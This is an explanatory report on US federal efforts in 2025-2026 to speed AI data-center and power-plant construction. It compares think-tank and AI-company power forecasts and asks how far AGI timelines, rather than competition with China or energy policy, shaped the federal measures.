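# US federal support for AI data centers and their power supply, and how far forecasts of AGI drove it

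## Data centers, power plants and what the federal government controls

From January 2025 to the end of 2026, the US federal government tried to speed up the building of data centers for artificial intelligence (AI) and the power plants that supply them. President Biden began the effort in his last week in office, and President Trump expanded it. The two administrations used federal land, permits, emergency powers over power plants, nuclear licensing and government laboratories.

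Over the same period, leading figures in the AI industry were forecasting that artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI system able to do almost any cognitive task a human can do, would arrive within a few years. Such forecasts, known as AGI timelines, give a government one reason to hurry, and competition with China gives it another. An administration that wants more coal, gas and nuclear power may also favor many of the same measures even if it has no view about AI. The importance of each motive varies from one measure to the next.

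### What an AI data center is

A data center is a facility that houses computers and the equipment that powers and cools them. More than 4,200 operate in the United States, according to an industry count in the Congressional Research Service's *Data Center Energy Infrastructure* (2025). Until recently, most of their work had little to do with AI. A 2024 estimate in the Congressional Research Service's *Data Centers and Their Energy Consumption* (2026) put AI's share of data-center energy at 10% to 20%.

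An AI data center uses an unusually large amount of electricity for its size. It runs on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that do many calculations at once, which operators pack close together so that they can exchange data quickly. One cabinet of 72 recent Nvidia GPUs draws more than 100 kilowatts, according to *What you need to know about AI data centers*, a guide from the research group Epoch AI. That is about as much as 100 American homes use, and roughly ten times as much as a cabinet in an ordinary data center. Fans cannot remove that much heat, so a liquid coolant flows through metal plates mounted on the chips. In data centers generally, about half the electricity runs the computing equipment and another 40% runs the cooling, according to *Data Centers and the Electricity Grid* (Lawson, Parfomak and Offutt, 2026), another congressional briefing.

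The computers do two kinds of work. One is training, which builds a model. Thousands of GPUs process large amounts of text, images or other data and adjust the model's internal numbers until its outputs improve. The chips run near full capacity for long stretches. The Congressional Research Service cites an estimate that training one large model took 50 gigawatt-hours, enough to power San Francisco for three days.

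Inference means running the finished model for users. Third Way's *How AI Uses Energy* notes that a single answer takes very little energy, but the total accumulates quickly. Newer uses, such as generating video or having a model work through a long task on its own, can take hundreds or thousands of times the energy of a simple text reply, according to the International Energy Agency's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*.

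The same building can often do both kinds of work, so a policy that helps data centers in general helps both. Biden's executive order of January 14, 2025, published in the Federal Register as *Advancing United States Leadership in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure* (2025), defines a narrower category, the frontier AI data center, as a data center able to develop a model that roughly matches or surpasses the state of the art. That standard rises as models improve, and it does not imply that AGI is near.

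Training and most inference can happen far from users. Epoch AI calculates that a signal takes about 12.5 milliseconds to travel from Texas to New York, while a model takes around ten seconds to write a long reply. Developers can therefore build wherever they find enough electricity, including on remote federal land.

### Gigawatts and terawatt-hours

A gigawatt (GW) is 1,000 megawatts (MW) of power, the rate at which a site uses or produces electricity. One GW is about the output of a large nuclear reactor, the average consumption of Seattle, or the needs of some 800,000 American households. Industry analysts usually call a data center "hyperscale" once it passes 100 MW. In November 2026 the largest AI data center was the Anthropic-Amazon campus at New Carlisle, Indiana. Its computing equipment alone could draw about 1,037 MW, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power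 capacity, 2026* (2026). By comparison, the city of San Diego uses about 800 MW on average.

A terawatt-hour (TWh) measures the energy used over a period. A site that draws 1 GW all year uses 8.76 TWh, and one TWh would supply about 95,000 average American households for a year. US data centers of all kinds used roughly 192 TWh in 2024, or 4.7% of national consumption, according to an Energy Department study that Lawson and colleagues cite. That is an average draw of about 22 GW.

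Terawatt-hours show how much fuel and generation a year of computing takes, while gigawatts show whether the grid can meet demand at a given moment. Utilities have to plan for the times of year when the grid is under the most strain.

### Why power became the bottleneck

A large data center takes about two years to build, based on Epoch AI's figure for OpenAI's Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* gives a range of 1 to 3.6 years for the sites it covers to go from the start of construction to 1 GW of capacity. The 1-year figure is a projection by the AI company xAI for its Colossus 2 site.

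Most of the equipment that brings electricity to such a site has a longer lead time, the time from the decision to build something to its first useful operation. A new transmission line takes four to eight years in advanced economies, according to NS Energy's *Energy and AI key findings from the IEA*. A developer with permits and equipment can build a gas plant in one to three years, but turbines are scarce. In July 2026 the manufacturer GE Vernova had a turbine backlog of 116 GW and was taking reservations for 2031 delivery, according to Martucci (2026) in *GE Vernova gas turbine backlog climbs to 116 GW*. Its competitor Siemens had lead times of three years or more, according to Penrod (2026) in *Siemens' gas turbine backlog nears 70 GW as company expands manufacturing*. A new reactor takes longer to build than a gas plant and also needs a federal license.

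A power plant cannot supply the grid without interconnection, the approval and equipment needed to join it. Quartz (2026) reported that plants completed between 2018 and 2024 typically took more than four years from requesting a connection to starting commercial operation, compared with less than two years for plants completed between 2000 and 2007. Delays were longest in the territory of PJM Interconnection, which runs the grid in all or part of 13 eastern and midwestern states and the District of Columbia. The average there had passed eight years by 2025.

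The existing system can serve new demand for most hours of the year, as Lawson and colleagues point out. The difficulty is the few hours of peak demand, typically on the hottest summer afternoons and the coldest winter nights. Before a utility connects a large load (a single customer big enough to affect the regional grid), it studies whether the grid could still meet demand in those hours. If it couldn't, the customer waits for new lines or power plants.

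Some developers try to avoid the wait by building their own gas plants on site. But only 2 GW, or 2.2%, of the on-site power that data-center developers had announced was running by mid-2026, according to an industry database that Lawson and colleagues cite. The IEA says a developer who relies on on-site gas has to build 30% to 70% more capacity than the data center needs, to allow for breakdowns and swings in demand, and must compete for the same scarce turbines. Data centers also face a shortage of the fast memory used in AI chips, which the IEA expects to last at least through the end of 2027.

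### Who controls what

An executive order is a president's written instruction to federal agencies. It can tell agencies how to use the powers they already have, but it cannot make new law or provide new money. A president's ability to help data centers therefore depends on the powers and money Congress has given the agencies, and Congress has left much of the regulation of electricity to the states.

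The federal government's most direct control is over land. The Energy Department, the Defense Department and the Bureau of Land Management can let private companies build on sites they manage. The government also controls environmental review under the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), which requires a study of environmental effects before most federal decisions on a project. A data center on private land that gets its permits from the state and county may need no federal decision, in which case faster federal review would not help it.

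The federal government also has several powers over electricity itself. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission licenses reactors. Under section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act, the Energy Secretary can issue emergency orders, including orders that keep a power plant running. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) regulates interstate transmission and wholesale sales of electricity. It generally acts independently of the Energy Secretary, who can propose a rule to it but cannot dictate the result. FERC's authority over the grid does not cover most of Texas, which has a separate system that does not trade power with neighboring states. This is a large gap because many AI data centers are going up there.

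States and utilities control most of what the federal government does not. State regulators set retail electricity rates and oversee local power distribution. State and local authorities decide where most data centers and power plants can be built, and state agencies issue many of the permits required by federal clean-air and clean-water laws. In most places, the local utility is a monopoly, and most developers still prefer to buy power from it.

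States have used these powers to slow construction as well as to attract it. In July 2026 New York paused state environmental permits for new hyperscale data centers for up to a year, and in August the governor of Texas ordered a pause until officials had audited the projects waiting to join the state's grid. In September the Texas utility commission adopted connection rules that were softer than its first draft, as DiGangi (2026) reported in *Texas PUC adopts softened rules on data center interconnection*.

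The boundary between state and federal authority is least clear when a very large customer connects to the interstate grid. The customer buys power at retail, which states regulate, but connects to lines that FERC regulates. In October 2026 FERC rejected most of a PJM plan that would have cut power to large customers without matching new generation. One reason was that the plan intruded on state jurisdiction (Howland, 2026, *FERC rejects most of PJM's large load interconnection plan*). Two bills in Congress would state explicitly that FERC has authority over such connections.

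### The main federal actions by date

Most of the federal action in the first year came through presidential orders. The Energy Department began using its own land the day after the July 2025 permitting order, an approach that Lyons-Burt (2026) calls the department's signature move in *Can the Grid Keep Up With AI?* Much of the activity shifted to FERC from October 2025. Bloomberg Law's *Energy Regulator's Data Center Order Walks State Power Tightrope* (2025) covered the first of FERC's data-center orders to PJM. Sorg and Paullin (2026) reported in *Federal Regulators Tell Electric Grid Operators to Fix Their Rules* that the broader orders of June 2026 stopped short of what the administration had wanted. Grid operators responded in November with proposals that Howland (2026) describes in *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC*.

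| Date | Action |
|---|---|
| January 14, 2025 | Biden orders agencies to find federal sites for frontier AI data centers |
| January 20, 2025 | Trump declares a national energy emergency |
| January 21, 2025 | Trump hosts the announcement of Stargate, a private data-center venture |
| April 8, 2025 | Trump signs orders in support of coal power |
| May 23, 2025 | Trump signs four orders on nuclear power, including faster reactor licensing |
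| July 23, 2025 | The White House publishes its AI Action Plan, and Trump orders faster federal permits for data centers |
| July 24, 2025 | The Energy Department selects four of its sites for data centers and power plants |
| October 23, 2025 | Energy Secretary Chris Wright directs FERC to start work on a rule for connecting large loads |
| November 24, 2025 | Trump launches the Genesis Mission, an AI program for science at the national laboratories |
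| December 18, 2025 | FERC tells PJM to write rules for connecting data centers to power sources |
| March 4, 2026 | Trump announces the Ratepayer Protection Pledge, a voluntary promise by technology companies to pay for their own power |
| May 18, 2026 | The Energy Department lets PJM call on data centers' backup generators as a last resort |
| June 18, 2026 | FERC orders regional grid operators to defend or change their rules on large loads |
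| July 16, 2026 | FERC orders new reliability standards for data centers and similar loads |
| July 2026 | The Energy Department's nuclear security agency picks the contractor Amentum to negotiate a lease at the Savannah River Site |
| September 2026 | An executive order makes "Super Intelligence" the government's official name for AI |
| October 2026 | FERC rejects most of PJM's plan for large loads |
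| November 2026 | Grid operators file their proposals in response to FERC's June orders |

### Three kinds of reasoning and three tests

Almost any of these actions could follow from more than one argument. Under AGI-timeline reasoning, a measure must take effect by a given date because AGI will arrive around then. Under race reasoning, the US must stay ahead of China in AI, and the argument includes no date or claim about AGI. Under energy-dominance reasoning, producing more domestic energy, especially coal, gas and nuclear, is good in itself. The name comes from a favorite phrase of the Trump administration.

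An official can believe all of these at once, but they lead to different choices. Someone working to an AGI timeline should care a great deal about speed and very little about fuel, and would take solar panels and batteries if they were available soonest. Someone committed to energy dominance should favor particular fuels even where they are slow, and should be content for any customer to use the power. Someone motivated by the race would also favor speed, but would have no particular year after which the effort would come too late.

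Three tests help tell them apart. One is whether the text of a measure mentions AGI or an equivalent, such as AI that matches people at most kinds of work. General praise for AI does not count, and neither does the phrase "Super Intelligence" in federal documents since September 2026, when it became the official label for ordinary AI. This test can miss a motive, because officials may hold a belief about AGI that their lawyers leave out of an order.

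A measure's wording can be checked against the date it will deliver power, which is the deadline in the order plus the lead time. If officials expect AGI in 2028, a measure that produces its first electricity in 2035 does not serve that expectation, however urgent its language. A near deadline is weaker evidence of AGI's influence than it seems, since presidents like to see results before their terms end.

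The remaining test is whether the measure is designed for frontier training or would serve any large customer. A lease open only to data centers that can train leading models suggests concern with frontier AI, while a rule that would help a steel mill just as much suggests general energy policy. But the law bars FERC from letting grid operators discriminate unduly among customers, so a rule on grid connections would have to be broad even if the people who asked for it were thinking only of AGI.

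## Think-tank plans that turned AGI forecasts into power targets

In 2024 and early 2025, before most of the federal measures, several think tanks and one widely read essay estimated how much electricity the largest AI sites would need. Their estimates for 2030 ranged from 5 GW to 100 GW for a single training cluster, the linked chips that train one model. The range is wide because each estimate depends on several uncertain inputs. Only some of the plans assume that AGI is near.

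### From computation to gigawatts

AI researchers measure a training run by the number of arithmetic operations it takes. The number of chips then depends on how many operations a chip can do each second, the share of that speed it reaches in practice (its utilization), and how long the training lasts:

chips = operations ÷ (operations per second × utilization × seconds of training)

power = chips × watts per chip

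Suppose a developer wants to complete a run of 10^26 operations in 100 days. Each chip can do 10^15 operations a second, about the speed of Nvidia's H100, and runs at 40% utilization. In 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, one chip completes about 3.5 × 10^21 operations, so the run needs about 29,000 chips. At 1.4 kW each, including cooling, networking and storage, they draw about 40 MW. A run a hundred times larger, on the same chips and schedule, would need 2.9 million chips and about 4 GW.

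The plans use forecasts about AI to estimate the number of operations. Nobody knows how much computation AGI would take, so the plans extrapolate from the growth of past training runs. Any plan that mentions AGI places it at a point on the projected curve.

A developer can do more computation without a proportional increase in power by training for longer and using more of a cluster's capacity. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-4 in its series *Compute in America* (2024). GPT-4 took about 70 times as much computation as GPT-3, but the cluster that trained it was only about six times as fast. The run lasted 95 days instead of 15, and utilization rose from 20% to 33%. The Institute for Progress calculates that developers can't gain much more this way. Perfect utilization would make a cluster at most 2.5 times as productive, and a developer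 planning a run of more than about 14 months would do better to start later with newer chips and methods. Together these limits leave room for an 11-fold saving, which would be used up in 18 months if computation grew fivefold a year.

According to Epoch AI, the computation used in frontier training runs has grown four- to fivefold a year, but their power demand has grown only 2.2-fold a year, because chips have become more efficient and runs have become longer. Over several years, the assumed growth rate affects a power forecast more than most other assumptions do. A 100 MW cluster in 2024 would become 11 GW by 2030 if power grew 2.2-fold a year, and about 100 GW if it grew 3.2-fold.

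### Plans built around AGI

The 100 GW figure comes from Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, in his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*. Its chapter *IIIa. Racing to the Trillion-Dollar Cluster* starts with the cluster that trained GPT-4, which it puts at about 10 MW, and multiplies computing capacity by ten every two years. At that rate, the largest cluster would need 1 GW in 2026, 10 GW in 2028 and 100 GW in 2030. The 2030 cluster would use more than a fifth of current US electricity production.

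Power grows as fast as computation in Aschenbrenner's forecast because he assumed that an H100's worth of computing would always need 1 kW. He expected some efficiency gains, but thought companies would use any breakthrough to do more computing rather than use less electricity.

Aschenbrenner thought it "pretty likely" that a cluster costing about $100 billion or less would be enough for AGI, and he projected a cluster of that cost by about 2028. The 100 GW cluster would come later, to train and run superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability), or to reach AGI if AGI proved harder than he expected.

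He wanted the clusters built in the United States because he feared that a government in the Middle East might seize them, or that China might steal the finished models. He asked the federal government to grant exemptions from NEPA, approve transmission lines faster, use its powers to open up land, and be willing to override utility regulation. His argument rested on his AGI timeline. Such rules, he wrote, stretch projects that should take a few years to a decade or more, and "We don't have that kind of time."

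Parts of Aschenbrenner's plan would make sense without the AGI forecast. He expected revenue from ordinary AI products to pay for the early expansion, and that revenue would be enough for a 1 GW cluster in 2026. The deregulation he asked for would also appeal to people who only wanted more gas production. The trillion-dollar cluster does depend on the forecast, because his main argument that it would pay for itself is that AI could take over a share of the world's office work.

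Aschenbrenner's engineering case was weakest on the supply of gas turbines. He calculated that about 1,200 new wells could fuel 100 GW of gas plants and that the plants would cost about $100 billion to build. He recognized that making enough turbines would be harder than drilling the wells, but thought it could be done. Two years later, the largest manufacturer was taking reservations for 2031. Aschenbrenner also stands to profit if his general forecast is right. He now runs a multibillion-dollar hedge fund based on the essay's principles, and its filings in February 2026 showed large bets on power generation, according to Fortune (2026).

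The official proposal closest to Aschenbrenner's came from the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a bipartisan body that advises Congress. In November 2024 its *2024 Report to Congress* (2024) recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" for "racing to and acquiring" AGI. The commission listed this first among its ten most important recommendations, and all 12 members voted for the report. It defined AGI as AI that matches or exceeds people in every cognitive domain and would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task, a higher standard than most definitions set.

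The commission asked Congress to authorize and fund multiyear executive-branch contracts with AI, cloud and data-center companies. It also wanted the Defense Secretary to give AI equipment a "DX rating," the highest priority in a system that makes suppliers fill defense orders before others. That rating could in principle let a data center get scarce electrical equipment ahead of other buyers.

The recommendation contains no power target or date. Its stated purpose depends on AGI being achievable, and a race to build AGI makes little sense unless it is reasonably close, but the urgency comes from competition with China. Axios (2025), which interviewed two of the commissioners, linked the idea to a broad bipartisan wish to outcompete China. Congress could have adopted the contracts and the priority rating for that reason alone.

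Epoch AI estimated that such a project, as a unified national effort, could reach a training run of about 3 × 10^29 operations by the end of 2027, instead of around 2030. As a share of the economy, it would cost less per year than NASA did during the Apollo program. Pooling the computing that American companies already had would alone gain about a year. A 100-day run of 3 × 10^29 operations on the chips in the example above would draw about 120 GW, so the project would also need much more efficient chips, a longer run, or both.

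### Plans built on the growth of computing

The Institute for Progress estimated, without relying on a forecast of AGI, that the largest clusters would need 5 GW by 2030. Tim Fist and Arnab Datta, who wrote the second and third parts of its series, extrapolated the fivefold yearly growth in training computation. They checked the result against companies' reported plans, including a 5 GW supercomputer that Microsoft and OpenAI had discussed for 2028. They expected the largest clusters to contain about a million chips by 2030, which implies roughly 5 kW per chip, far more than an H100 draws.

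Fist and Datta gave economic and security reasons for building these clusters in the United States. The country would capture more of the profits, could oversee the most powerful models, and could better protect them from theft. These reasons apply to any valuable frontier model, whether or not AGI follows. Their five-year deadline comes from the growth trend and the companies' plans, so their argument is closer to one about winning a race than to one about when AGI will arrive.

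In the third part of the series, the Institute for Progress proposed that the government create "special compute zones," areas where coordinated federal action would allow the rapid construction of clusters of at least 5 GW, and eventually tens to hundreds of gigawatts across the country. Suitable places included federal land, existing nuclear sites, areas with good geothermal potential, and coal plants about to retire, which already have heavy-duty grid connections.

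The zones were meant to give AI companies faster access to power in return for better security. Companies racing one another tend to underspend on security, since any one that slows down to protect its models from Chinese state hackers may fall behind. Fist and Datta thought faster access to power was the most valuable thing the government could offer them. The price of electricity matters less, because Fist and Datta estimated that an H100 data center cost about $45,000 per chip to build, or $11,250 a year over four years, and that electricity came to only about 5% of that yearly figure. A company therefore loses far more by leaving chips idle than by paying a high price for power.

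The federal actions they proposed included:

- a single official to coordinate the work across agencies
- categorical exclusions from NEPA, which spare whole classes of decisions a full environmental review
- federal financing for new kinds of power plant, such as advanced geothermal and small reactors
- use of the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the president direct industry for national defense, to speed up permits and relieve equipment shortages

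In a 2025 talk on the *Compute in America* series, Datta suggested using that act to give data centers priority for gas turbines. He blamed the bottleneck more on slow permits and the risk of lawsuits than on a lack of energy. The plan's 5 GW minimum shows that it was meant for frontier training, because few other customers could use a site that large. The series' third part appeared soon after Biden's January 2025 order on federal sites and criticized the order for requiring clean power and doing too little about permits.

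Fist and Datta made federal help conditional on security, so they did not treat speed as good in all circumstances. By August 2026, some employees of AI companies wanted frontier AI to be developed more slowly and had published an open letter asking governments to "pace" its development. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, by Fist, Khan and colleagues, set out what the government could usefully do whether or not it agreed with the employees.

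RAND, a research institute that does much of its work for the federal government, started with the supply of chips rather than the size of a training run. *AI's Power Requirements Under Exponential Growth* (January 2025), by Konstantin Pilz, Yusuf Mahmood and Lennart Heim, projected that the world's AI chips would draw 68 GW by 2027 and 327 GW by 2030 if their supply kept growing exponentially. It also projected that the largest single training site would draw up to 1 GW in 2028 and 8 GW in 2030.

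This calculation depends on the supply trend continuing. Pilz and colleagues extrapolated that trend without saying that AGI would sustain it, and a fall in chip orders would lower the result. They were concerned that power shortages and slow permits would push American companies to build abroad. TweakTown's *Future AI data center capacity could require 10 gigawatts by 2025* quotes their warning that this could weaken the US competitive position and increase security risks.

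RAND's later proposals are less specific to AI. Mahmood, Byrd and colleagues (2025), in *Possible Options for Unlocking and Securing U.S. Energy for AI Production*, advised the White House on raising energy capacity, which they considered key to faster AI progress and US competitiveness. RAND's *What Is Blocking U.S. Power Expansion for AI* recommends better federal planning and permitting, faster grid connections, equipment that gets more out of existing power lines, and extra generation and cuts in demand during emergencies. Most of these measures would also help other large power users, such as a steel mill waiting for a grid connection. The exception is RAND's *Evaluating Potential Artificial Intelligence Energy Capacity at Different Data Center Sites* (2026), which rated 17 Energy Department sites for large AI data centers and found that most had moderate potential.

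Two other Washington think tanks argued for more computing without forecasting AGI. *The AI Power Surge*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), models AI's growth on earlier technologies, comparing a two-year boom like the dot-com era, a five-year expansion like that of the personal computer, and a slower one like the second industrial revolution. In the most aggressive case, total investment reaches $2.35 trillion by 2030. Two of the scenarios are named after periods of rapid investment that ended long ago, so the model allows for AI spending that rises quickly and then levels off.

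The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025) argued that AI breakthroughs depend on amassing computing power, and that the United States should combine its lead in computing with diplomacy to build a US-led AI ecosystem abroad. This argument is about the AI race, and it would hold as long as more computing power produced better AI, regardless of when AGI arrived.

### How much power frontier training needed by 2026

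The plans for special sites share an assumption that frontier training would soon need several gigawatts in one cluster, by 2028 in Aschenbrenner's version and by 2030 in the Institute for Progress's. By late 2026 companies had built sites of about 1 GW. These were the largest, according to Epoch AI:

| Data center | Company | Power for computing equipment | Computing capacity, in H100 equivalents |
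|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, Memphis | SpaceXAI | 1,246 MW | 1,475,000 |
| New Carlisle, Indiana | Anthropic and Amazon | 1,037 MW | 818,000 |
| Stargate Abilene, Texas | OpenAI and Oracle | 824 MW | 1,019,000 |
| Prometheus | Meta | 676 MW | 770,000 |
| Fairwater Atlanta | Microsoft | 636 MW | 769,000 |

Colossus 2 had overtaken New Carlisle since Epoch AI's ranking of early November, which put it at 946 MW. The order is uncertain, since Epoch AI expects about one estimate in five to be off by more than a factor of 1.4. Cooling and other equipment add 20% to 50% to the power in the table.

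Aschenbrenner's forecast for 2026 was about right. He expected a cluster with a million H100 equivalents and 1 GW of power, and Colossus 2 has exceeded both figures. According to Epoch AI, the record for computing capacity at one site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. That is a little over threefold a year, almost exactly the rate he forecast.

His figure for 2028 looks far too high. The largest project that Epoch AI tracks, Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, should reach 2,263 MW in the second quarter of 2028, less than a quarter of the 10 GW he expected. New Carlisle should reach 1,925 MW that year. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) came closer, describing 2 GW as feasible in 2028 and predicting severe problems with permits and equipment for a 9 GW system in 2030. RAND's total of 68 GW by 2027 also looks high. The 99 sites in Epoch AI's data could draw a total of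 20.4 GW in late 2026, although the data leave out many smaller and older sites.

The size of a data center does not show how much of it a training run uses. In December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models the company released that year took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. He attributed most of the recent growth in capabilities to better algorithms. On the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) noted in *backslashN's Shortform* that the total number of operations includes the later stages of training as well as the first.

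The earlier plans implied much larger runs. GPT-4's 95-day run used about 25,000 chips. If those were Nvidia A100s, as Aschenbrenner says, the run took roughly 2 × 10^25 operations. Fivefold growth each year from GPT-4's release in 2023 would lead to a run of about 2.5 × 10^27 operations in 2026, which would take 1 GW on the chips in the worked example. A run of 10^26 operations takes 40 MW, or about 2% of the computing capacity at Colossus 2. Using all of Colossus 2 at the same utilization would finish that run in about two days.

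Fist and Datta estimated that each year better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given result by a factor of three, while the amount of computation grew fivefold. That made growth in computation the larger of the two contributions, and they argued that better algorithms made additional computing more valuable. By Kaplan's account, algorithms mattered more than computation, at least at one leading company. CSIS's *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance* had warned of sudden jumps in efficiency, like the one achieved by the Chinese company DeepSeek, and gave them as a reason forecasts of power demand varied so much.

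Kaplan's statement covers most, but not all, of Anthropic's 2026 models, and someone replying to backslashN's post pointed out that the largest, Mythos and Fable, may have used more. Other companies may train differently. The fivefold trend also describes the world's largest training run each year, so it can continue while most good models stay small.

The stronger reply is that data centers do more than train final models. Companies run many experiments before they settle on a design, and Kaplan still calls computing "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Companies also need chips for inference, which means running trained models for users. Aschenbrenner noted in 2024 that only about 45,000 of Meta's 350,000 H100s were in its largest training clusters, and he expected inference to take a strong majority of chips as products spread. Fist and Datta thought a roughly even split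 between training and inference made the most economic sense.

This reply is a better argument for a large total amount of power than for giant sites. Inference for different users and separate experiments can run in different places. A single training run can also span several locations, as those for Google's Gemini 1.0 and OpenAI's GPT-4.5 reportedly did, according to *Trends in AI Supercomputers*. Fist and Datta themselves expected a 5 GW cluster to cover more than one campus. If several 500 MW sites can do the work of one 5 GW zone, the government can help more by speeding up ordinary grid connections than by assembling a few very large sites on federal land.

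Companies have still kept building larger sites, and the largest training runs may eventually use their full capacity. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) projects that the biggest training runs of 2030 will need 4 to 16 GW if current growth continues. According to the report, developers can probably find enough power for runs of about 10 GW, so energy is unlikely to stop the growth of training before the end of the decade.

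## What the AI companies asked the government for

From 2024 to 2026, AI companies gave the government their own estimates of how much power they needed. They mostly asked for faster permits, easier grid connections and financial help, usually citing competition with China, jobs or growing demand. Anthropic came closest to making an argument based on AGI timelines. In a March 2025 letter, it asked for 50 GW by 2027 and also forecast that "powerful AI," its term for something close to AGI, could arrive as early as late 2026.

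The power figures are hard to compare because they count different things:

| Request | Power | Deadline | Main reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI to the White House, September 2024 | 5 GW per campus | None | Jobs, growth, China |
| OpenAI to the Commerce Department, late 2024 | Possibly 100 GW for AI | 2030 | Jobs, growth, China |
| Anthropic to the White House, March 2025 | 50 GW of new power for AI | 2027 | Powerful AI, security, competition |
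| OpenAI to the White House, March 2025 | No figure | 2030, China's target date for leading in AI | China, with AGI approaching |
| Anthropic's public report, July 2025 | At least 50 GW for AI in total | 2028 | Security, economic leadership |
| OpenAI to the White House, October 2025 | 100 GW a year for the whole country | Every year from 2026 | China, jobs, growth in users |

### OpenAI's 5 GW data centers

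In September 2024, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and other technology leaders attended a White House meeting. OpenAI then gave officials a document on the benefits of building 5 GW data centers in various states, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Pitched White House on Unprecedented Data Center Buildout* (2024).

OpenAI's *Infrastructure is Destiny* (2024) describes a 5 GW campus with 2 million GPUs that would cost $100 billion and bring in $40 billion a year. That is $50,000 and 2.5 kW per GPU. All of Microsoft's data centers together had a capacity of 5 GW at the start of 2024, according to Data Center Dynamics' *Here's the 5GW, 30 million sq ft data center pitch doc*. An OpenAI source told the outlet that the 5 GW figure was illustrative, not definitive.

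OpenAI based the size on trends in the computation that frontier models need, but most of the document is about jobs and economic growth in 12 states. For example, OpenAI estimated that running one campus in Texas would create or support about 48,000 jobs. Only 4,000 of those would be at the data center, and the rest would come from its suppliers and from workers' spending.

In its pitch, OpenAI asked for a partnership with government and for policies that support new energy and data centers, but it did not list specific federal actions. It presented the choice as one between AI led by the United States and its allies and AI led by China. The pitch did not mention AGI, but *OpenAI reportedly wants to build 5-gigawatt data centers* (Meyer, 2024) connected the plan to OpenAI's ambition to build systems as intelligent as people. It also reported experts' doubts that anyone could supply so much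 power.

Later that year, OpenAI gave the Commerce Department a much larger number. It wrote in its *Response to NTIA Request for Comments on Bolstering Data Center Growth* that AI models might require 100 GW by 2030, half of all the capacity it expected North America to add by then. OpenAI asked for grants, incentives and simpler regulation. It also said it supported the goals of NEPA, the environmental review law, and described a modernized grid running on renewables such as wind and solar.

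OpenAI's language changed with the administration. In its March 2025 submission, it opened with a quotation from Trump and suggested a national-security waiver from NEPA, although it still wanted faster permits for solar and wind farms. Its June letter to a House working group had "American energy dominance" among its main subjects, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Inside OpenAI’s wishlist for the House AI-Energy working group* (2025). The reasons OpenAI gave in these documents therefore partly reflect what it thought would persuade its readers.

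### The March 2025 responses

In February 2025 the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy asked for comments on its planned AI Action Plan. Anthropic (2025) replied on March 6 that powerful AI "will be built during this Administration" and could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027. In a post on its website, the company was firmer, saying it expected powerful AI in late 2026 or early 2027.

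Anthropic defined powerful AI as a system that:

- matches or exceeds Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines
- can use any interface available to a person doing digital work
- can work through complex tasks on its own for hours, days or weeks
- can control laboratory equipment, robots and manufacturing tools through digital connections

This is at least as demanding as most definitions of AGI, so the letter passes the test of mentioning AGI or an equivalent.

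Anthropic projected that by 2027 training a single frontier model would take about 5 GW, that several developers would need similar amounts, and that running the finished models would add to the demand. It proposed a national target of 50 GW of additional power for the AI industry by 2027, more than twice the average draw of all US data centers in 2024. Anthropic wanted agencies to speed up permits and transmission approvals, work with states and local governments to reduce their permit requirements, direct existing federal funds to energy projects, and explore using federal land. It warned that without enough power, American developers might move abroad, where their models would be easier to steal.

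The AGI forecast and the power target are less closely linked than their matching dates suggest. Anthropic used the forecast to argue that the whole Action Plan was urgent. In the section on energy, it based its case on the growing size of training runs and the need to stay competitive, and those reasons would hold even if powerful AI came later.

The deadline, the end of 2027, was also very hard to meet. It was less than three years away, which was too little time to build most new transmission lines, so most of the 50 GW would have had to come from projects already under way or from plants on or near the data-center sites.

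A week later, OpenAI's vice president of global affairs, Christopher Lehane, responded for the company that the American AI industry was approaching AGI (Lehane 2025). He argued that AGI raised the stakes of the race with China, but he gave no year for its arrival and no number of gigawatts. The only deadline he mentioned was 2030, the year by which China aimed to lead the world in AI.

Lehane asked for "AI Economic Zones" where governments would speed up permits, including through exclusions from NEPA. He also proposed a law to expand transmission lines, fiber connections and gas pipelines, on the scale of the 1956 act that created the interstate highways. Like the Institute for Progress, he suggested using the Defense Production Act to put data centers' orders for gas turbines, transformers and switchgear ahead of other customers'.

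Google and Microsoft made more conventional arguments. Google welcomed Trump's goal of AI dominance in its *Response to the National Science Foundation’s and Office of Science & Technology* (2025), and in its summary asked federal and local governments to reform their policies to meet "surging energy needs." According to Converge Digest's *Google calls for clean energy reform and small nuclear reactors*, Google has also asked for faster federal permits, more transmission, support for small reactors and advanced geothermal power, and continued funding for the Energy Department's loan office.

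Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, asked the Senate for faster federal permits in May 2025. In written testimony quoted in Reuters' *Microsoft to urge senators to speed permitting for AI* (2025), he attributed growing electricity demand to AI, new factories and wider electrification. This argument for faster permits would apply to many industries. At the same hearing, Altman told senators that he could not think of a more important federal investment for AI than energy, S&P Global reported.

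### Anthropic's plan for 2028

Anthropic's more detailed plan, *Build AI in America* (July 2025), moved the deadline for 50 GW from 2027 to 2028 and made 50 GW the minimum for AI's total capacity, not the amount to be added. Anthropic now expected a single training run to use a 2 GW data center in 2027 and a 5 GW one in 2028. Four months earlier, it had expected runs to need 5 GW by 2027.

Anthropic reached the new total partly by adding up the needs of individual companies. If four or five American developers each needed 5 GW for their most advanced training runs, frontier training would take 20 to 25 GW. Many forecasters expected inference to need at least as much, which would bring the total to at least 40 to 50 GW. Anthropic also cited outside forecasts, including RAND's projection that AI would need 117 GW worldwide by 2028. The United States accounted for almost half of the world's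 data-center power use, so its share would be a little over 50 GW.

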